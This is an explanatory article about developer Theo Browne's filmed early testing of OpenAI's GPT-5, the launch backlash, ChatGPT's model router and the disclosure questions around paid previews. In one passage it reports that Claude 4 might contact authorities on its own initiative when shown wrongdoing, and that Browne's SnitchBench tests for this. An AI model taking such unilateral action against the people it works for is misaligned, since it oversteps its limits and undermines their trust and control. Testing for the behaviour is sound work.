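# Theo Browne's part in the GPT-5 launch and his later reassessment

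## The filmed GPT-5 preview and what its testers said

Theo Browne is a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Theo - t3.gg. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave Browne and four other developers early access to its next model, GPT-5, and filmed them trying it. The model and the video both came out on 7 August 2025. Browne praised GPT-5, but many users disliked it, and some of them called him a shill. He answered that the GPT-5 they were using was not the one he had tested.

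### Browne's channel and company

Browne worked as an engineer at Twitch, the livestreaming site, and at a startup before he founded Ping Labs, according to AI Engineer's *Theo Browne*, a conference organiser's biography of him. Ping Labs joined the startup programme Y Combinator in the winter of 2022 with a product that helped livestreamers broadcast together. Web developers knew Browne for the T3 Stack, a bundle of tools for building websites in the programming language TypeScript. His videos also covered web development before shifting towards AI. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the week after GPT-5 came out, describes him as having become "a bit of an AI YouTuber" over the previous year.

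Browne had covered an OpenAI model before GPT-5. In February, under his channel name, Theo (2025), he published *OpenAI Fights Back (GPT 4.5 is wild)*, a 25-minute video whose description pointed out that GPT-4.5 cost 25 times as much as Claude, Anthropic's rival model. He had also written his own test, SnitchBench. It is the subject of the oldest post on a page about Browne kept by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models and was another of the five in OpenAI's video. Anthropic had reported that Claude 4 might contact the authorities if it was told to take initiative and shown evidence of wrongdoing, and Browne wrote SnitchBench to find out whether other companies' models would do the same.

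The main product of Browne's company, T3 Chat, lets people converse with AI models made by other firms, according to the conference listing for his *Everything we knew about software has changed* (2026). In a 2026 interview, Indie Hackers' *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr as a creator*, Browne said that T3 Chat had reached seven-digit annual revenue the year before, and that sponsors paid for almost all of his video work. He said his payroll was more than $80,000 a month, while advertising and subscriptions on Twitter, YouTube and Twitch brought in about $21,000.

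Those figures date from after the preview, but T3 Chat was already on sale by then, and Browne had linked to it under the GPT-4.5 video. His interests partly conflicted. T3 Chat needs good models from companies like OpenAI, but it also competes with ChatGPT for subscribers. A channel about AI gains viewers from early access to a big release whether the review is positive or negative.

### GPT-5 and three ways of using it

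GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written requests, including requests for code. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI called GPT-5 its strongest coding model to date, with particular gains in building website interfaces and finding bugs in large codebases.

Most people used GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a chat website and app. On release day, it began to replace GPT-4o, o3 and several other models as the default there. A router chose which model answered each request, sending some messages to a fast model and others to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Paying users could also pick GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

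Developers can skip ChatGPT and use the API, which lets their own software call a model directly. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, found the API version of GPT-5 simpler to describe than the ChatGPT version. Developers chose one of three sizes (regular, mini or nano) and set the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works on a problem before answering, to minimal, low, medium or high. The regular size cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for the same amounts with Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time.

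A coding tool, such as Cursor, Codex CLI or Claude Code, connects a model to a programmer's files. When the programmer describes a change, the tool sends the model that request, the tool's own standing instructions and the relevant files. It then carries out the edits and commands in the model's reply and returns the results so that the model can continue. One model can do well in one coding tool and badly in another because each tool supplies different instructions and finds different files.

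OpenAI's published scores also came from a particular set-up, with GPT-5 run at high reasoning effort. OpenAI noted that this was the upper bound of what someone using ChatGPT might experience. It reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the 477 tasks it had validated on its own systems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software. A developer who set the API to high could get quite different results from a ChatGPT user whose question went to the fast model, though both could truthfully say they had used "GPT-5".

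### The preview at OpenAI's headquarters

The clearest account of the preview comes from Willison (2025), who published it on release day. A couple of weeks earlier, OpenAI had invited him to its headquarters for a "preview event", for which he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. He guessed that he would be shown either GPT-5 or the downloadable models OpenAI was about to release.

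Willison reports that OpenAI invited five developers, including him, gave them all early access to the new models, and asked them to spend a couple of hours experimenting while a professional camera crew filmed. He does not say whether the other four signed the same papers he did, though it would be odd if OpenAI had let anyone in without signing.

The five testers were Browne, Willison, Claire Vo, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. Vo founded ChatPRD, an AI assistant for product managers, and hosts the podcast *How I AI*. Hylak co-founded Raindrop, a company that monitors other companies' AI products. Wang, who goes by swyx, co-hosts Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for engineers who build with AI. All five wrote software with language models or made a living explaining how to do it.

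The access continued after filming ended. By release day, Willison had used GPT-5 as his everyday model for two weeks. He has since said that he received preview access in exchange for appearing in the launch video. He does not say how long Browne had the model or whether Browne had the same arrangement.

It is unknown whether OpenAI paid Browne, or on what terms. Willison called the filmed hours "paid time" in a parenthesis within a sentence about all five developers. The parenthesis also refers readers to his own disclosures, so it is firm evidence only that Willison was paid.

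Testers can address the problem through disclosure, as Willison does. He lists his sources of income and says that he takes no compensation for writing about specific topics on his blog, because his credibility is one of his most valuable assets. By that account, OpenAI paid for his time on film, not for his review. The distinction is real, but a reader may still wonder whether a pleasant afternoon at the company's offices affects what a reviewer writes afterwards.

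### What Browne tried

Browne gave his verdict mostly on camera, and the written accounts of it are by other people. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, published that September, swyx recalled that each tester at the filmed session brought a favourite quick check and that Browne "did the Hexagon ball thing". This test usually asks a model to write a short program in which a ball bounces inside a spinning hexagon. The program has to handle gravity and make the ball rebound properly from the moving walls. Anyone can judge the result in seconds, since a bad program lets the ball stick to a wall or fall straight through it.

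The test also looks good on video, which may be part of its appeal. But the task is small, since the model writes one self-contained program from one request and doesn't have to understand existing code or work around a colleague's decisions. A convincing hexagon is some evidence that a model can turn simple physics into working code, but it shows very little about how the model would handle a week's work in a large codebase.

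On 8 August Browne posted a video titled "Everything you need to know about GPT-5 (+ mini and nano)". The title includes the two smaller models that OpenAI sold through the API, which suits an audience of developers. Birchtree summed up his reaction to the early model as "He loved it". Neither swyx nor Birchtree says which coding tools Browne used, what reasoning effort he chose or which rival models he compared with GPT-5. Their accounts show that he was enthusiastic and that swyx thought he "changed tune post release". They don't include his strongest claims or his reasons for them, and the other testers put more in writing.

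### What the other testers found

Hylak made the most detailed case for GPT-5 as a coding model in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, which came out with the model. He had used it in Raindrop's product, Cursor, Codex and Canvas (ChatGPT's editing window), and called it "unequivocally the best coding model in the world".

Hylak's best example is a dependency conflict, in which the code packages a program uses require incompatible versions of other packages. His team hit one when they added new versions of two packages, Vercel's AI SDK and Zod. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, running in Cursor, could not resolve it. Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Code, reasoned for a while, made a guess, edited some files, re-ran the installation and finished with a list of things the team might try. GPT-5 went from folder to folder running a command that shows why each package is present, and took notes.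 When it found an inconsistency, it stopped to work out the cause. It then resolved the conflict by changing the necessary lines across several folders.

This is better evidence than a bouncing ball, because the team had a real problem, not one invented to make a model look good, and two other strong models had already failed to solve it. It is still only one problem, with apparently one successful run. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the models from those of the tools, since o3 was run in Cursor and Opus 4 in Claude Code, and Hylak does not name the tool used with GPT-5.

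In a second comparison, Hylak asked each model for a website where people could report whether an AI model had become worse. GPT-5, in Cursor, built it in one attempt with a working database. o3, also in Cursor, produced a plan, then the bare frame of an app, and still had no working site after three follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4 produced a more playful design without a database. The newer Opus 4.1 attempted the whole site but ran into build errors that took several rounds to fix.

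Latent Space also carried a note from swyx about the filmed session, in which GPT-5 worked through three layers of nested code to update an old project. In his September article, swyx wrote that he had spent dozens of hours over several months using Claude Code on that codebase without success. GPT-5 added logging to the code, had swyx read the logs back to it, and found the solution. Latent Space concluded from this that single requests involving few tools cannot show how a model handles long work on real code. That criticism applies to Browne's hexagon and to Willison's best-known test, which asks a model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle.

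GPT-5 received less praise outside programming. Hylak judged it worse at writing than GPT-4.5, and perhaps worse than GPT-4o. When he tried to improve his LinkedIn posts, he found that GPT-4.5 stayed closer to his tone and gave him more text he would use. On the same day, OpenAI called GPT-5 its most capable writing collaborator yet.

In *An exclusive inside look at GPT-5*, Vo described a related weakness. She asked GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to write the same product requirement documents, which set out what a new product should do and for whom. GPT-5 was stronger on technical writing, functional requirements and code, but it tended to put technical detail ahead of business context and could skip questions that a product manager would want to ask first. She compared GPT-5 with an older OpenAI model, so her results are weak evidence of how it compared with Claude or Gemini.

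Willison was the calmest of the group. He called GPT-5 his new favourite model and said that it rarely made mistakes, but also that it was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones. Over two weeks he never wanted to re-run a request on a different model. This praise is sincere but limited, because someone who never switches models learns little about how the others would have done. He also recorded failures, such as GPT-5 sorting a table of prices wrongly until he told it to do the sorting in code.

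One of Willison's corrections is relevant to all five testers. He first wrote that he had not spotted a single hallucination, by which he meant a confident false statement about the real world. Readers disputed this, and he agreed with one who suggested that his habits were protecting him. After years of practice, he avoids requests that tend to produce hallucinations, such as asking for web addresses from a model that cannot search. A newcomer to ChatGPT lacks those habits and would have seen more errors from the same model.

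Hylak had expected something like this, guessing that most non-developers would not see the point of GPT-5 for a few months, until other companies had built it into their products. He also estimated that software engineering was about 65% of the way to full automation before GPT-5 and about 72% after it, but these figures deserve less weight because neither was based on a measurement.

### From a few tasks to a verdict

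The preview is good evidence that GPT-5 fixed Hylak's dependency conflict and got swyx's old project running, since both men described the task, what had failed before and what the model did. Showing that it is "the best coding model in the world" would take a much wider sample of work than five people could supply in two weeks. The computer scientist David Bader wrote on release day in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that testing before release rarely captures the full breadth of a model's performance, and that it takes millions of users to find the limits. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* calls release day the worst day to review a model, because so much is still unknown.

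The five testers were using preview models, which OpenAI could change at any time before 7 August and, as Willison later said, did change. More testers would have added breadth but would not have solved this problem. Hylak's fix in late July or early August would carry over to a customer's ChatGPT only if that customer got much the same model at a similar reasoning effort. OpenAI decided which model customers got, and the router set the reasoning effort for anyone who left ChatGPT on its default setting.

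## What users met after the release

### How ChatGPT chose a model

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any stated intent, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which responses users preferred and when they switched models by hand.

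The two models were very different. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. So someone who had used o3 daily could open ChatGPT, ask their usual kind of question and get an answer from GPT-4o's successor.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, also had early access, and he repeatedly sent the router the same request for code that would draw an otter using a laptop on a plane out of basic shapes. The task is hard because the model has to draw without seeing the result, but the request is one short sentence and looks easy. He reported in One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff* that about two thirds of the time ChatGPT replied instantly, presumably with its weakest model. The rest of the time it thought for six or seven seconds and produced a much better otter. A person who tried once and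 gave up would probably have judged GPT-5 by the weaker model.

Adding "think hard" improved Mollick's odds. When he selected GPT-5 Thinking himself and encouraged it, the model worked for at least 30 seconds and added a steaming coffee cup and passing clouds he hadn't asked for. His two-thirds figure comes from a single task, and he doesn't say how many times he ran it. But he wrote before the release, so the fault that OpenAI admitted to the day after launch can't explain the figure.

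### The failure on 7 August

That fault was in the router, which OpenAI staff also called the autoswitcher. It broke on release day. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that it had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

Altman admitted to one fault on one day, and did not say how many requests it affected or which model answered them. In the same post he said OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary", the point at which a request counts as hard enough for the reasoning model, so the company apparently thought the router needed work even when it was running. The fault also could not easily explain complaints about GPT-5 Thinking from people who had selected it themselves. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of reactions from the first days, the blogger Zvi warned that it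 was often unclear whether people were reacting to the router or to one of the models behind it.

OpenAI made its corrections over about a week. On 8 August, Altman promised to show which model was answering and to make thinking easier to trigger manually. The next day, according to Zvi, OpenAI moved GPT-5 Thinking into the main model menu and let users hover over another menu to see which model had answered. One person Zvi quotes had complained about having to find Thinking in a sub-menu. The following week, ChatGPT offered a choice of Auto (the default), Fast and Thinking, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash*.

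For many people the new system was still an improvement. In a follow-up post, Zvi quotes Altman as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of users on Plus, the $20-a-month plan, from 7% to 24%. Part of the rise may have come from people choosing Thinking by hand. Heavy users, however, complained of unpredictable routing and reduced access to reasoning models, according to AI News (2025), a daily digest of posts about AI.

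Two other decisions also angered users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and some users grieved for it. Platformer quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and brought the model back for paying users. OpenAI also limited Plus subscribers to 200 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week at launch, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, though messages the router sent to Thinking did not count toward the limit. OpenAI later raised the limit to 3,000.

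Some people were also disappointed with the model itself. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, said each earlier step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump but GPT-5 was not noticeably better, a complaint that even a perfect router would not have resolved.

### Complaints and praise from programmers

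The router can't have caused what programmers disliked in their coding tools, because these tools call the API, where "GPT-5" means only the reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The API uses medium reasoning effort unless a developer changes it.

Programmers complained anyway. On Cursor's forum, a user started a thread called *GPT 5 is really bad (at least in Cursor)*, writing that GPT-5 was poor at following instructions and so slow that reorganising the code by hand would be quicker. In one simple edit, GPT-5 had added duplicate server calls and explained in a comment that they were there "just in case".

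Another user in the thread spent two hours and 27 requests on some Python code. GPT-5 wrote 100 lines of special handling when it should have corrected one search pattern. The user threw the work away and gave the problem to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, which solved it on the first attempt. Claude had an advantage because the user first had it read the whole failed conversation.

In *GPT5 is worse than 4.1-mini for text and worse than Sonnet 4*, posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, hitradostava (2025) reported that GPT-5 was slow in Cursor and often failed at tool calls, which models use to open files or run commands. hitradostava also tried GPT-5 in a summarising service at several reasoning settings and got worse results than with GPT-4.1 mini. The user wondered whether a routing layer was sending some of the coding to a smaller model, but the API had no such layer.

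The Cursor thread suggests more likely causes. One user noticed that Cursor's standing instructions banned a kind of heading that the user's own rules required, and that GPT-5 used many tokens trying to resolve the contradiction. Someone from Cursor said that heavy demand might be slowing requests. Altman had reported that API traffic roughly doubled in a day, and by the time of Zvi's follow-up, OpenAI claimed to have doubled GPT-5's speed inside Cursor. Hylak, who had praised GPT-5 most strongly as a coding model at launch, still called it fantastic when it had the right software around it. But he said that companies had just replaced Claude Sonnet's name with GPT-5's in their products, and that "it's gonna take more than that".

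Some users on the same forums praised GPT-5. One user in the hostile Cursor thread said that it had solved things they never could. The user who opened *GPT-5 Main Discussion Thread*, also on Cursor's forum, said that it was far better than any other model in very large codebases, where it found the right places to edit and updated the code that depended on each change. This user wasn't sure whether to credit GPT-5 or changes that Cursor had made around the release. On Hacker News, one person said that GPT-5 had fixed a bug after three weeks of failed attempts with Sonnet 4. The next commenter said that GPT-5 had made some failing tests worse, and that Sonnet had fixed both the old faults and the new ones.

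Users disagreed even about what GPT-5 was good at. The admirer on Cursor's forum thought it handled vague requests unusually well. AI News reported that users of Cline, another coding tool, found it excellent with precise requests but brittle with ambiguous ones. It also reported that about 6.9% of GPT-5's attempted edits in Cline failed, a higher rate than Claude's.

People tend to post about a tool when it has infuriated or delighted them, and a thread with "really bad" in its title attracts the angry ones. The posts are decent evidence that particular failures happened, especially where the writer describes the code. They don't show how often GPT-5 failed, because nobody counted the times it did an adequate job. Cursor users in Zvi's wider collection were split, and many rated the answers as good as or better than before and objected mainly to the wait.

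### The scores of August 2025

Benchmarks give a success rate, but only for one choice of settings. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared OpenAI's figure of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The 0.4-point gap is about two of the 477 tasks.

OpenAI had also left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because their solutions did not run reliably on its systems. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% on the full set if it had failed all 23, and about 76% if it had solved them all. Claude's score falls between the two, so the published figures don't establish which model was better. OpenAI had disclosed the omission, and also that it gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, which did not help o3.

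A fairer comparison runs every model inside the same simple coding agent. AI News relayed one such run on SWE-bench Verified from the first two days. GPT-5 solved about 65% of the tasks, level with Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly behind Claude Opus at about 68%. (AI News calls the Opus model "Opus 5", evidently a mistake, since Opus 4.1 was the newest at the time.) GPT-5 mini solved about 60%, against 71% in OpenAI's own tests. Much of a published score evidently depends on the software around the model, which fits the experience of programmers who put GPT-5 into tools tuned for Claude. But the simple agent was not Cursor, so these results don't show how GPT-5 performed there.

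Reasoning effort made an even larger difference. At high effort, GPT-5 ranked first on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. At minimal effort, it ranked below GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick drew on this ranking to say that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst", perhaps within a single conversation.

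Mollick's point about inconsistency holds, but the ranking is only indirect evidence for it. OpenAI says that GPT-5 at minimal effort in the API is a different model from the fast one in ChatGPT, so Artificial Analysis had not measured the fast model that ChatGPT's router was serving. GPT-5 at medium effort, the API's default, also beat every rival on the Artificial Analysis index, so the default setting probably didn't cause the trouble programmers had in Cursor, unless Cursor had turned the effort down.

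In OpenAI's tests, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort above low improved its scores only a little on finding simple facts in a long document, but by quite a few points on reasoning about charts. A router has to predict from the wording of a request how much the extra effort will help. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory has studied routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router could be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system.

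### What became of routing

You nevertheless expected routing to last, partly because it lets companies keep using older models for questions whose answers don't change. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. In the meantime, it also used the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October it began sending them to an updated version of the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant.

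When GPT-5.1 followed in November, Plus subscribers could choose between GPT-5.1 Auto, Instant and Thinking, according to help text copied into *ChatGPT level of confidence*, a message-board thread. OpenAI then began to cut back routing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December the company stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and of Go, a cheaper subscription, to reasoning models. Free users had been among those who gained most from the router, since few of them had used a reasoning model before GPT-5.

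OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4o. By March, Auto had become an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a settings menu, according to a copy of OpenAI's notes on devicebase. With GPT-5.5, Instant could still pass a request to Thinking, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explained how to turn this off. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* later announced a slider that let Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thinking, and a Think button for free users.

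Users now normally choose for themselves how much ChatGPT thinks. In late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium and High for Plus subscribers, with higher levels on more expensive plans. Automatic thinking is still available on company plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected, and that users can adjust this in their settings. Enterprise administrators also have routing controls. OpenAI's help pages direct Plus and Pro subscribers to the model menu to choose how much ChatGPT thinks, but don't explicitly say that automatic switching has ended on those plans.

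## Browne's reassessment and the criticism of early access

### The follow-up video

By the week after the release, Browne had posted another video about GPT-5, and viewers were calling him a shill. Birchtree described the new video as "basically an apology video that isn't really an apology". According to Birchtree, Browne didn't apologise because the GPT-5 now available to the public was not the one he had tested.

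This defence is compatible with his original praise. Browne could have loved the preview model, described it truthfully and still misled viewers who then used a different version. Birchtree doesn't report which differences he found, whether he ran the same request on both versions, or whether he retracted any particular claim. It also doesn't say whether he noticed the change in ChatGPT or in a coding tool, which would help a great deal in identifying the cause.

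Birchtree reports that Browne denied that his part in the launch had affected his opinion. He also seemed to have decided that being genuine was not worth the abuse it brought him. Birchtree disputes both points.

### Why the tested GPT-5 may have seemed better

About three weeks after the release, Willison said that the preview models had changed several times during his two weeks of access, and that this made it harder for him to evaluate the model OpenAI launched. So Browne was very probably right in the literal sense that the model he used on camera in late July was not exactly the one released on 7 August.

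Willison didn't say what had changed, or whether the models got better or worse. Companies usually alter a model before release to improve it, but they may also make it cheaper to run or more cautious, and either change can reduce quality. One user, whose remarks appear with Zvi's follow-up post, had liked Horizon Alpha, an anonymous model on the website OpenRouter that turned out to be an early version of GPT-5. This user found both the released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking slightly worse at creative writing. That is one person's taste in prose, and nothing connects Horizon Alpha with the version Browne used.

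Willison himself still favored GPT-5 after the changes. Three weeks after the release it was still his everyday model, and he was using Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, for many jobs he had previously given to Claude Code. During the preview he had never wanted to re-run a request on a different model, but now he occasionally turned to Claude Opus 4.1 when GPT-5 disappointed him, especially on code. Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 in the same week as GPT-5, so he may simply have had a better alternative. If the last changes before release had badly damaged GPT-5 as a coding model, Willison would probably have noticed.

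A second possible explanation is ChatGPT's router, which could account for the difference even if the model hadn't changed. As Willison understood it, the router's faults on release day sent most requests to the weaker model. Hylak, who had praised GPT-5 highly that morning, wrote a day later that ChatGPT was "really bad right now" and that he had no idea how OpenAI had let it happen. In the same remarks, which Zvi collected, he warned that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API.

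Hylak had also used GPT-5 outside ChatGPT, so he could see a wide gap between his experience and that of ChatGPT users without assuming that OpenAI had swapped the model. A similar difference may explain Browne's disagreement with his critics. If he did most of his testing through the API or a coding tool while they used ChatGPT, both sides could have described what they saw accurately and still disagreed completely.

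The router can't account for a worse result in Cursor, though, so if Browne's disappointment came from his coding tools, he needs another explanation.

Reasoning effort and the tool's own instructions could explain why GPT-5 seemed worse after the preview. Hylak said that GPT-5 at minimal effort "behaves like a completely different model". Among the other reactions in Zvi's collection, Conrad Barski was unimpressed by GPT-5 in Codex CLI and thought it a bad sign that he felt he had to end every request with "think hard". Another user posted the command that sets Codex CLI to high effort, apparently expecting people to need it. A tester whose preview ran at high effort could have later used the same tool at its ordinary setting and found GPT-5 less capable.

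Which model performed better could also depend on the tool. A user called Sully thought Claude Opus in Claude Code was still unbeatable for programming, but found Claude Sonnet slightly worse than GPT-5 in Cursor. Hylak recommended the updated Codex CLI as the best place to try GPT-5. These accounts show how easily a change of settings could be mistaken for a change of model, but they don't reveal what settings OpenAI gave Browne.

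Results varied even when the model and the software stayed the same. Edwin Hayward, who was programming with GPT-5 through the API, compared it to a lottery in which he sometimes got a genius and sometimes a model that could barely follow his code. If that is right, a tester who tries a handful of tasks may just get lucky, and the model will then seem to have got worse when results are poorer over the following weeks.

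The least flattering explanation is that Browne's first impression was too favourable. Zvi quotes one critic, writing as Fredipus Rex, who claimed that OpenAI had overtrained GPT-5's high-effort versions on single-request tests "that get the YouTubers impressed". The critic gave no evidence about the training, but the hexagon test that swyx remembers Browne running is that kind of test.

First impressions can also be too harsh. Matt Shumer, another early tester, got access on 21 July and was disappointed at first. He thought the model was "GPT-4.2 at best", and for about a week of daily work he noticed nothing dramatically better than Claude 4 Opus or GPT-4.1. He had read the same hype as everyone else, and it seems to have raised his standards more than his opinion of the model.

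These explanations don't exclude each other, and Browne could have encountered all of them in one week. A simple experiment could have separated them by running the same requests several times on the preview and the release, in the same tool and at the same reasoning effort. Browne was among the few people outside OpenAI who could have kept preview results for comparison. Birchtree doesn't mention him showing any.

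### The case against early access

Birchtree first argued that people should "never never never never" make extremely confident statements about a new language model in the first few days of using it, because the same cycle keeps repeating. A new model becomes the clear leader, users find its faults, and the excitement fades. Birchtree thought this had happened with Grok 4 a few weeks earlier and happened with every Gemini release.

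The advice is sound, but "the first few days" doesn't quite describe the testers' experience. Willison and Shumer both had GPT-5 for about two weeks before its public release, longer than most reviewers get with a phone before launch. But time with a preview is less informative if the model keeps changing. People also have to decide in the first week whether to pay for a new model or move their work to it, so a careful verdict in September comes too late for them.

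Reviewers can help readers by claiming less. The economist Tyler Cowen also had early access, and his short review was as enthusiastic as anyone's. He said that GPT-5 did much better than o3 on his topics of interest, and gave examples from economic history and the cuisine of northern Ghana. Zvi approved because Cowen wasn't making a grand claim or recommending the model to everybody. The programmer Taelin, impressed by GPT-5's work on some very hard bugs, said there was "no way this model is bad", though he still didn't know whether it was usable for serious programming. Both men sound sincere, but Cowen would have had much less to retract if GPT-5 had later disappointed him.

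This is also why the lesson Birchtree attributes to Browne seems wrong. Browne got into trouble because his sincere reaction to a few tasks became a verdict that viewers applied to their own work, not because of his sincerity alone. Birchtree's advice was to keep being excited or annoyed in public, but to be careful about saying anything definitive.

Birchtree also complained that being with OpenAI and taking part in its launch had probably made Browne like the model more. Birchtree was sure that Browne believed his own denial, but expected the setting to amplify feelings he already had. The blogger said he had been far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than he would have been on an ordinary weekly call. He thought professional reporters were better than influencers at putting such excitement aside.

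Even an honest denial of influence is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what has swayed them. But the effect can't be overwhelming, since Willison attended the same filmed session and still said that GPT-5 was no dramatic departure from earlier models. Birchtree's evidence is one man's memory of his own mood, and nobody compared testers who visited OpenAI with similar testers who got the model at home. It is reasonable to suspect some influence on Browne, but impossible to say how much.

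OpenAI's control over the filming is easier to document. The company picked the five developers, the place and the time, and decided what went into the finished video. Willison (2025) remarked that most of his edits "related to SVGs of pelicans" (SVG is an image format that a model can draw in by writing code). He was on camera for a couple of hours, but the audience mostly saw his best-known joke. That selection isn't sinister, since the pelicans are entertaining to watch, but a company making a launch video has no reason to include the dull half hour in which its model gets something wrong.

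The non-disclosure agreement that Willison signed also mattered because testers under such an agreement can't compare results with outsiders until the product is public. Comparing results is the quickest way to discover that a good one was a fluke.

OpenAI did not control what the testers published elsewhere, as far as their reviews show. Hylak's launch-day article criticised GPT-5's writing, and Vo's comparison found faults in its product documents. Both criticisms were public on the first day, but someone who watched only the video would have missed them.

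### The case for it

Those reviews are the main argument for early access. Without them, the only detailed information about a new model on release day would come from the company selling it. An OpenAI employee, Aiden McLaughlin, announced that GPT-5 was "way better than claude 4.1 opus" at software engineering. Zvi looked at the results and concluded that this did not seem true. OpenAI's launch presentation also included misdrawn charts, and the first demonstration in its announcement was a game with a bug that let the player jump in mid-air indefinitely. Outsiders found these mistakes quickly, but people who have already used a model for two weeks are better placed to find problems that aren't visible in a presentation.

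Testers can also report faults while there is still time to fix them. Willison doesn't say whether the changes he noticed came from testers' complaints, though gathering complaints is a common reason to hold a preview.

The two benefits of early access conflict. Feedback is useful only if the company can still change the model, but every change makes the tester's review a less reliable guide to what customers will get. A company could avoid most of this conflict by giving reviewers the final version for the last few days and telling them it was final. It could also tell them which reasoning effort they were using. Browne would then have known whether his praise applied to the product.

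### What testers tell their audiences

Viewers can allow for a reviewer's connections only if they know about them. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for clear disclosure of a "material connection" between a seller and someone who endorses its product. This means any connection that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The guides list payment, free products and early access as examples.

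A tester's connection to OpenAI is obvious in OpenAI's own video but less so when he reviews the same model on his own channel. Whether Browne met the Commission's standard depends on his terms with OpenAI and what he told viewers in each video, but neither Willison nor Birchtree records these.

Browne did name sponsors. The description of his GPT-4.5 video thanked Augment Code, which sells an AI coding assistant, and included a link for companies that wanted to sponsor a video. It also linked to T3 Chat without mentioning that Browne's company makes it. Regular viewers probably knew this, but someone who found the video by searching for GPT-4.5 might not have known that Browne sold access to the models he reviewed.

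Willison's disclosures are unusually thorough. In June 2025, weeks before the preview, Willison (2025) added a disclosures section to his website, modelled on one by the writer Molly White. He promised that if he ever started taking payment to write about particular topics, he would say so there and in the relevant post.

He also labels individual posts, and the collection in Willison (2026) shows how much the terms can vary. NVIDIA sent him a preview unit of the DGX Spark, a small computer for running AI models. He told readers they could consider the review his first sponsored post if they liked, but NVIDIA had paid him no cash and set only an embargo date. The company did not ask for editorial input, and he wrote that he would not have granted it. When Microsoft showed him a new coding tool in Seattle, it covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but did not pay for his time. His post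 on the GPT-5 session mentioned the payment without giving the amount.

Other writers stated their ties to AI companies prominently. Hylak called himself "an early-access partner of OpenAI" near the top of his review in Latent Space. Platformer's column on the GPT-5 backlash opens with a disclosure that the columnist's boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Such a brief statement can't remove a bias, and readers still have to guess how much to discount the review, but it makes the charge of secret promotion hard to sustain.

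### Browne on GPT-6.2 Astra

Browne continued to test OpenAI's models before release. He was an early tester of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and on the day it came out he called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Shumer, another early tester, called the model basically unusable.

Browne disliked Astra, though he said it was an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed. He also said it was world-class at 3D work and games and occasionally found a really good new solution. He thought its code had improved considerably and that it was extremely good at operating a computer.

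His testing had become much more demanding. 新智元 describes a project called ts-rust, in which Browne has AI models rewrite TypeScript, the language behind his T3 Stack, in another language, Rust. He had already used more than $300,000 worth of tokens on it. The article reports that one test ran for seven days with no progress. A job of this size can expose failures that a bouncing ball test would not, such as a model losing track of its plan or undoing its earlier work. But it is only one project, and an unusual one, since few programmers need to rewrite a whole language.

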